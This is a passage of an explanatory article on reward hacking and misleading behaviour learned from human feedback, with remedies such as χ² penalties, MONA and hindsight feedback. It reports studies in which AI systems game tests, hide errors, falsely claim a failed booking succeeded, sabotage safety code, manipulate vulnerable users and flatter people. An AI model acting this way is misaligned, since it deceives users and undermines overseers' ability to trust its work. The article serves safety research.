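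The theory covers a single prompt and a simple model, but the team tested two of its implications on real language models. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks two responses correctly. The team stopped counting a wrong ranking as an error if the worse response scored below the language model's average. Across 13 reward models, this adjusted measure usually predicted the language model's improvement better, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

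The second test compared partial credit with all-or-nothing reward. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, had to follow two instructions in each response. When it already followed one much more often than the other, giving half a point for each could teach it only the easier one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. When the instructions were about equally hard, both schemes tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and all-or-nothing reward failed.

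### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the improvement that a proxy can bring. If r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, then

true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much more often the new policy does things that were rare under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.9 and a language model learns to always give the same response. If the base model gave that response half the time, χ² is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, and a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63. If the base model gave it one time in a hundred, χ² is 99, and even a proxy gain of 3 guarantees only that the true result falls by no more than 1.5.

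The formula suggests training on the proxy reward minus a penalty based on χ². The usual KL penalty penalises very rare behaviour much less. If the trained model always gives a response that the original model gave one time in a million, the KL divergence is 13.8, while χ² is about a million.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty so that it compares how often two policies reach each situation and take each action there. The usual penalty compares the actions that the policies would choose in the same situation. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step looks almost unchanged by that measure, although the patient's glucose may eventually drift far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

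| Median true reward | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
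| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the base policy. The new penalty prevented this in all five tasks and did better than the KL penalty, though only slightly for the chatbot. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which the team could identify only because it knew the true reward. Staying close to the base policy can also limit how much an agent improves. In the pandemic task, the agent avoided disaster but did far worse than one trained on the true reward. And if the base policy always crosses the rug, the penalty would just keep the robot crossing it.

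### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

A program can instead lower the scores of individual responses that look unfamiliar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) do this for best-of-n sampling in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They train a small network to reproduce some of the reward model's internal calculations on ordinary responses. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar kinds of response, so the program subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score, then picks the response with the highest result.

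They tested the method with a small Llama model on school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH-500) and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The network was trained only on responses to GSM8K problems. Each cell below gives the accuracy at the best number of samples, then the accuracy with 512 samples.

| Score used to pick the response | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
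| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, but on the other two tests the program did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking response. Much of the benefit there came from not using a bad reward model. Yu and colleagues also prove that the method beats ordinary best-of-n sampling, but their proof covers only a simplified linear setting. The program will sometimes reject an unusually good response because it looks unfamiliar, much as the cautious robot in inverse reward design avoids a pot of gold.

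### Approval for one step at a time

Some reward hacking takes several steps, with an early action setting up a later reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the early action with that reward, so it teaches the whole plan. In *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind remove that credit. Each action earns only its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. Training therefore does not reward the agent for later results that the overseer did not foresee. TAMER ignores later judgements for a similar reason.

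In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. It did not learn this under MONA, which gave the test-writing step no reward for passing the tests later. In another experiment, a robot in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, while under MONA it pushed in one.

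MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. If an easy test looks good to the overseer, the agent will learn to write easy tests. MONA can also make the agent less useful, because the agent has no incentive to take a step whose benefits the overseer does not see.

### Cheating by current language models

Anthropic studied reward hacking in coding tasks from its own production training. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about possible hacks, through extra training documents or prompts, and then trained it on tasks they knew were vulnerable to hacks. One hack made a program exit early with a signal that meant success, so the tests appeared to pass. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in situations where cheating earned no reward. When asked to work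 on code for AI safety research, including a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Telling the model during training that these hacks were acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, though it still learned to cheat. The effects of a faulty reward can therefore depend heavily on the instructions given with it. The team chose vulnerable tasks and supplied the hacks, so the study shows what such training can cause but not how often this happens in normal development.

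More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) by Gray Swan, a security startup that runs its own safety tests on AI agents. Across 25 scenarios, cheating ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates measure behaviour in the chosen scenarios but do not show what caused it. A model might cheat because its training rewarded cheating, because it learned about cheating from text, or because a scenario made cheating look acceptable. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different rewards and give them the same tests.

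## What goes wrong when people reward what looks good to them?

OpenAI used people's comparisons of video clips to teach a simulated robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge, fixed this particular problem.

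The robot would have learned the trick even if the reward model had predicted people's judgements perfectly, because the judgements themselves were wrong. This differs from a badly written reward, which leaves out something its designer wants, and from an over-optimised reward model, which gives high scores to behaviour that people would reject if they saw it. Collecting more comparisons helps with over-optimisation, but here people would only have repeated their mistake. The owner of the robot on the six-cell floor would have the same problem if her camera showed only the dock. She would prefer the recording in which the robot arrives sooner, and so reward it for crossing the rug.

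### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only part of each run, forms a belief about the rest, and makes a noisily rational choice between runs based on how good each one probably was. Standard training treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so with enough data the agent learns to maximise how good its runs look to the rater.

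They define two failures by comparing the agent with the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the agent looks better than the best policy would, and the rater overestimates its results by more.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the agent's results by less, but the results are worse.

A PhD student overjustifies if they spend a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked and leave no time to plan the next steps. Lang and colleagues prove that if the best-looking policy looks better than the truly best policy but performs worse, it must be overjustifying, deceptively inflating (making the rater overestimate its performance), or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

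In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package that requires them. The rater reads only the log. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt loses 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, but if it does and the installation fails, it loses one more point because the user dislikes hidden failures.

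After a hidden failure, the log mentions only the drivers. Suppose the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, and that it failed and hid the error, which is worth −5. The log then looks worth −2. If the installation succeeds half the time, the figures are:

| | True value | How it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Successful installation | 11 | 11 |
| Failure with an error message | −4 | −4 |
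| Hidden failure | −5 | −2 |
| Average if the agent reports errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Average if the agent hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

Training therefore favours hiding errors. Reporting them looks better to the rater only if the rater is more than 83% sure that a log like this hides a failure.

A suspicious rater causes a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the rater is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 but looks worth −4.4 to the rater. Trying to install CUDA and reporting any error is worth −2.5 and looks worth the same to the rater, so the agent will attempt an installation that will probably fail to avoid seeming to hide something.

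### When the missing information can be recovered

A developer could try to correct for the rater's limited view. If the program has an exact model of what the rater would believe after reading each log, it can sometimes infer the true value of every run from the rater's choices.

This works in a second example, where an agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, an add-on. A successful NumPy installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, which the user dislikes. A log that mentions only Python could mean that the agent stopped after installing Python or that it also installed NumPy without a message. The program can calculate the value of stopping from other runs with unambiguous logs, then use the rater's judgement of the ambiguous log to work out the value of installing NumPy without a message.

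It doesn't work for CUDA, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. From the rater's choices, we can infer only an average of the values of success with and without suppression. A reward function could fit every choice while giving an enormous reward for success with errors suppressed and a very low one for success without, and an agent trained on it would suppress errors.

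In general, the relative values of the runs can be recovered only if every change to the rewards that alters them also changes the rater's average judgement of at least one log. Where this holds, small errors in the rater's assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four simulated cases where standard training had chosen the wrong policy. It led to the best policy in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. They gave the program the simulated rater's exact beliefs, whereas a developer would have to estimate the beliefs of real people, which differ from person to person.

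### More convincing without being more correct

A rater can also see a whole answer but not have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this worse. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. They trained it with either a reward model built for this task or one based on general preferences between chatbots. A second model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

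The team then paid people to judge the models' work, with a bonus for correct judgments. Thirty-five people had three minutes for each question, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program.

| Task | Rise in approval after training | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
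| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The trained question-answering model invented more believable evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test a student tried.

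How much this reveals about normal training is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages, so they couldn't check the answers against them. Under these conditions, training could teach a model little except how to sound right.

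They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from having the full text. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

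In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique, Wen's team defended the flaws in the reward models as deliberate. They argued that people with little time can't check long documents either, and that many developers shorten texts to save computation. That is a fair defence of the passages missing from the reward model's texts, but not of asking the language model questions it had no way to answer. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to persuade people when it has no way to find the right answer, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens when the model could have learned to be right.

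*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in shopping advice. Training on human-style feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements also became more common.

### Learning which users to mislead

A model usually has little information about a paid rater, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a model trains on its users' own ratings. Language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a chatbot based on Llama 3, a small model from Meta, trained on these ratings over several rounds.

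In one setting, the chatbot had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, much as Lang and colleagues would predict. In another setting, users described harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs again, and the chatbot learned to encourage those urges.

Most real people would presumably object to such encouragement, so the team repeated the second test with only 2% of users responding well to it. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. A small minority is enough because the chatbot can tell users apart. If it had to treat everyone alike, it would give sensible advice, because that would please 98% of users.

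This also makes the behaviour hard to detect. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) showed no difference between the original chatbot and the one trained with 2% vulnerable users.

No real people took part. The descriptions of vulnerable users also hinted that they were gullible, though the chatbot still learned to target them without that hint. Testing this training on real users would be hard to justify ethically, but researchers can more easily study existing models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. It measures how often models use manipulative tactics and, separately, whether people's beliefs and decisions change. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) focuses on measuring and detecting manipulation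 that targets people's vulnerabilities.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. Its replies flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

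OpenAI first blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It gave a fuller account on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, but called this an early assessment. The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI gave no measurements that separate their effect from that of the other changes, so outsiders can't tell how much.

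Before release, the new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. The trial was unlikely to expose sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward.

Even a slight preference for flattery among raters can lead training to produce a lot of it. Suppose raters choose the more flattering of two responses 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives that response a reward 0.2 points higher. If the penalty for moving away from the original model has a weight of 0.1, a model that gave the two responses equally often before training will give the flattering one 88% of the time afterwards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions that link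 preference data to a biased reward, and that reward to changes in the model's behaviour.

In August 2026, *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* found that sycophancy gets worse in agents, which use extra software to work through a task in steps. The test used 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. The paper points out that many safety methods depend on people correcting the model repeatedly. Those methods could make sycophancy worse if each correction pushes the model towards agreeing with the person.

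### When people disagree

Besides sharing mistakes, raters may want different things. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer blunt advice and 40% always prefer gentle advice. Their pooled answers look the same as if every rater chose blunt advice 60% of the time. A reward model that gives each response one score can't represent two groups with opposite preferences, and a language model trained on it may be blunt with nearly everyone.

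With more than two options, the majority doesn't always win. Suppose raters also compare both kinds of advice with evasive advice, and every pair comes up equally often:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Blunt | Gentle | Evasive |
| 40% | Gentle | Evasive | Blunt |

The Bradley–Terry formula now gives gentle advice the highest score. It predicts that 58% of people would choose gentle over blunt advice, but only 40% would. Gentle advice scores so high because people always choose it over evasive advice. It may be a sensible compromise, but nobody decided that it should rank first, and it would score below blunt advice without the evasive option.

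*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. For each response, its reward model predicts a range of scores and the probability of each. A wide range suggests that hidden context may be affecting the judgements.

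A developer can then choose how much risk to accept. If 60% of people score blunt advice at 5 and the rest score it at −4, while everyone scores gentle advice at 1, blunt advice has the higher average, at 1.4. A developer who wants to avoid very bad results would still choose gentle advice. This caution lets a minority with strong objections overrule the majority, which may be right for medical advice and wrong for jokes. The method doesn't settle whose judgement should count, and Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open the question of when it can estimate the range of scores accurately.

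### Waiting for the consequences

One remedy is to ask people for their judgement after they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a chatbot that advises shoppers. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. During training, a language model played the shopper. In the ordinary version, this simulated shopper rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. In the hindsight version, it gave its rating after making a decision and learning the simulated result, such as whether the television it bought had the resolution it needed.

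The simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. This holds even if the simulator makes errors, as long as they are unrelated to the chatbot's claims. The ordinary chatbot, by contrast, learned to say that products had features they lacked.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots, across ten scenarios. Buying a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement counted as −1, buying nothing as 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product as 1.

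| | Ordinary feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. The hindsight chatbot also invented fewer facts on a general test, even though it was trained only on shopping. But its sycophancy score barely changed, from 0.685 before training to 0.667 after.

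These are the best results for any remedy discussed here, but the task suits the method unusually well. Each shopper had one clear requirement that a program could check immediately. The effects of medical or career advice may take years to appear, and feedback after a short delay can reward the wrong thing. In another of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and their later ratings reflected how it had gone. The simulated experience was pleasant, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. MONA uses an overseer's approval instead of later results, but that depends on the overseer's foresight, which hindsight feedback was meant to replace.

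### AI judges and written rules

AI systems can also check for harm that people miss. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced harmful behaviour, but not reliably. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about its success and started talking users out of the trip, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. GPT-4o mini was worse at recognising this than lies. In the conversations about harmful urges, it caught most of the bad examples, but the chatbot learned to misbehave from the borderline ones that remained.

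Mixing in standard safety data did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could have concluded that the problem was gone.

Another approach is to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tested a detector of this kind that had been almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it. The detector did little better than guessing on their own programming model, which had learned to mislead people without being deliberately trained to.

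*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a better result for debate, in which models argue against each other in front of a judge. The finding applies to AI judges, since RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. People might also benefit from hearing both sides, but Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors.

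Written rules can guide a judge, but someone still has to apply them. When Williams and colleagues gave their AI judge a list of principles, it did not consistently do better than a judge with a general instruction to look for harm. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released its GPT-4o update. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would hold back a model over its behaviour even if trial users liked it.
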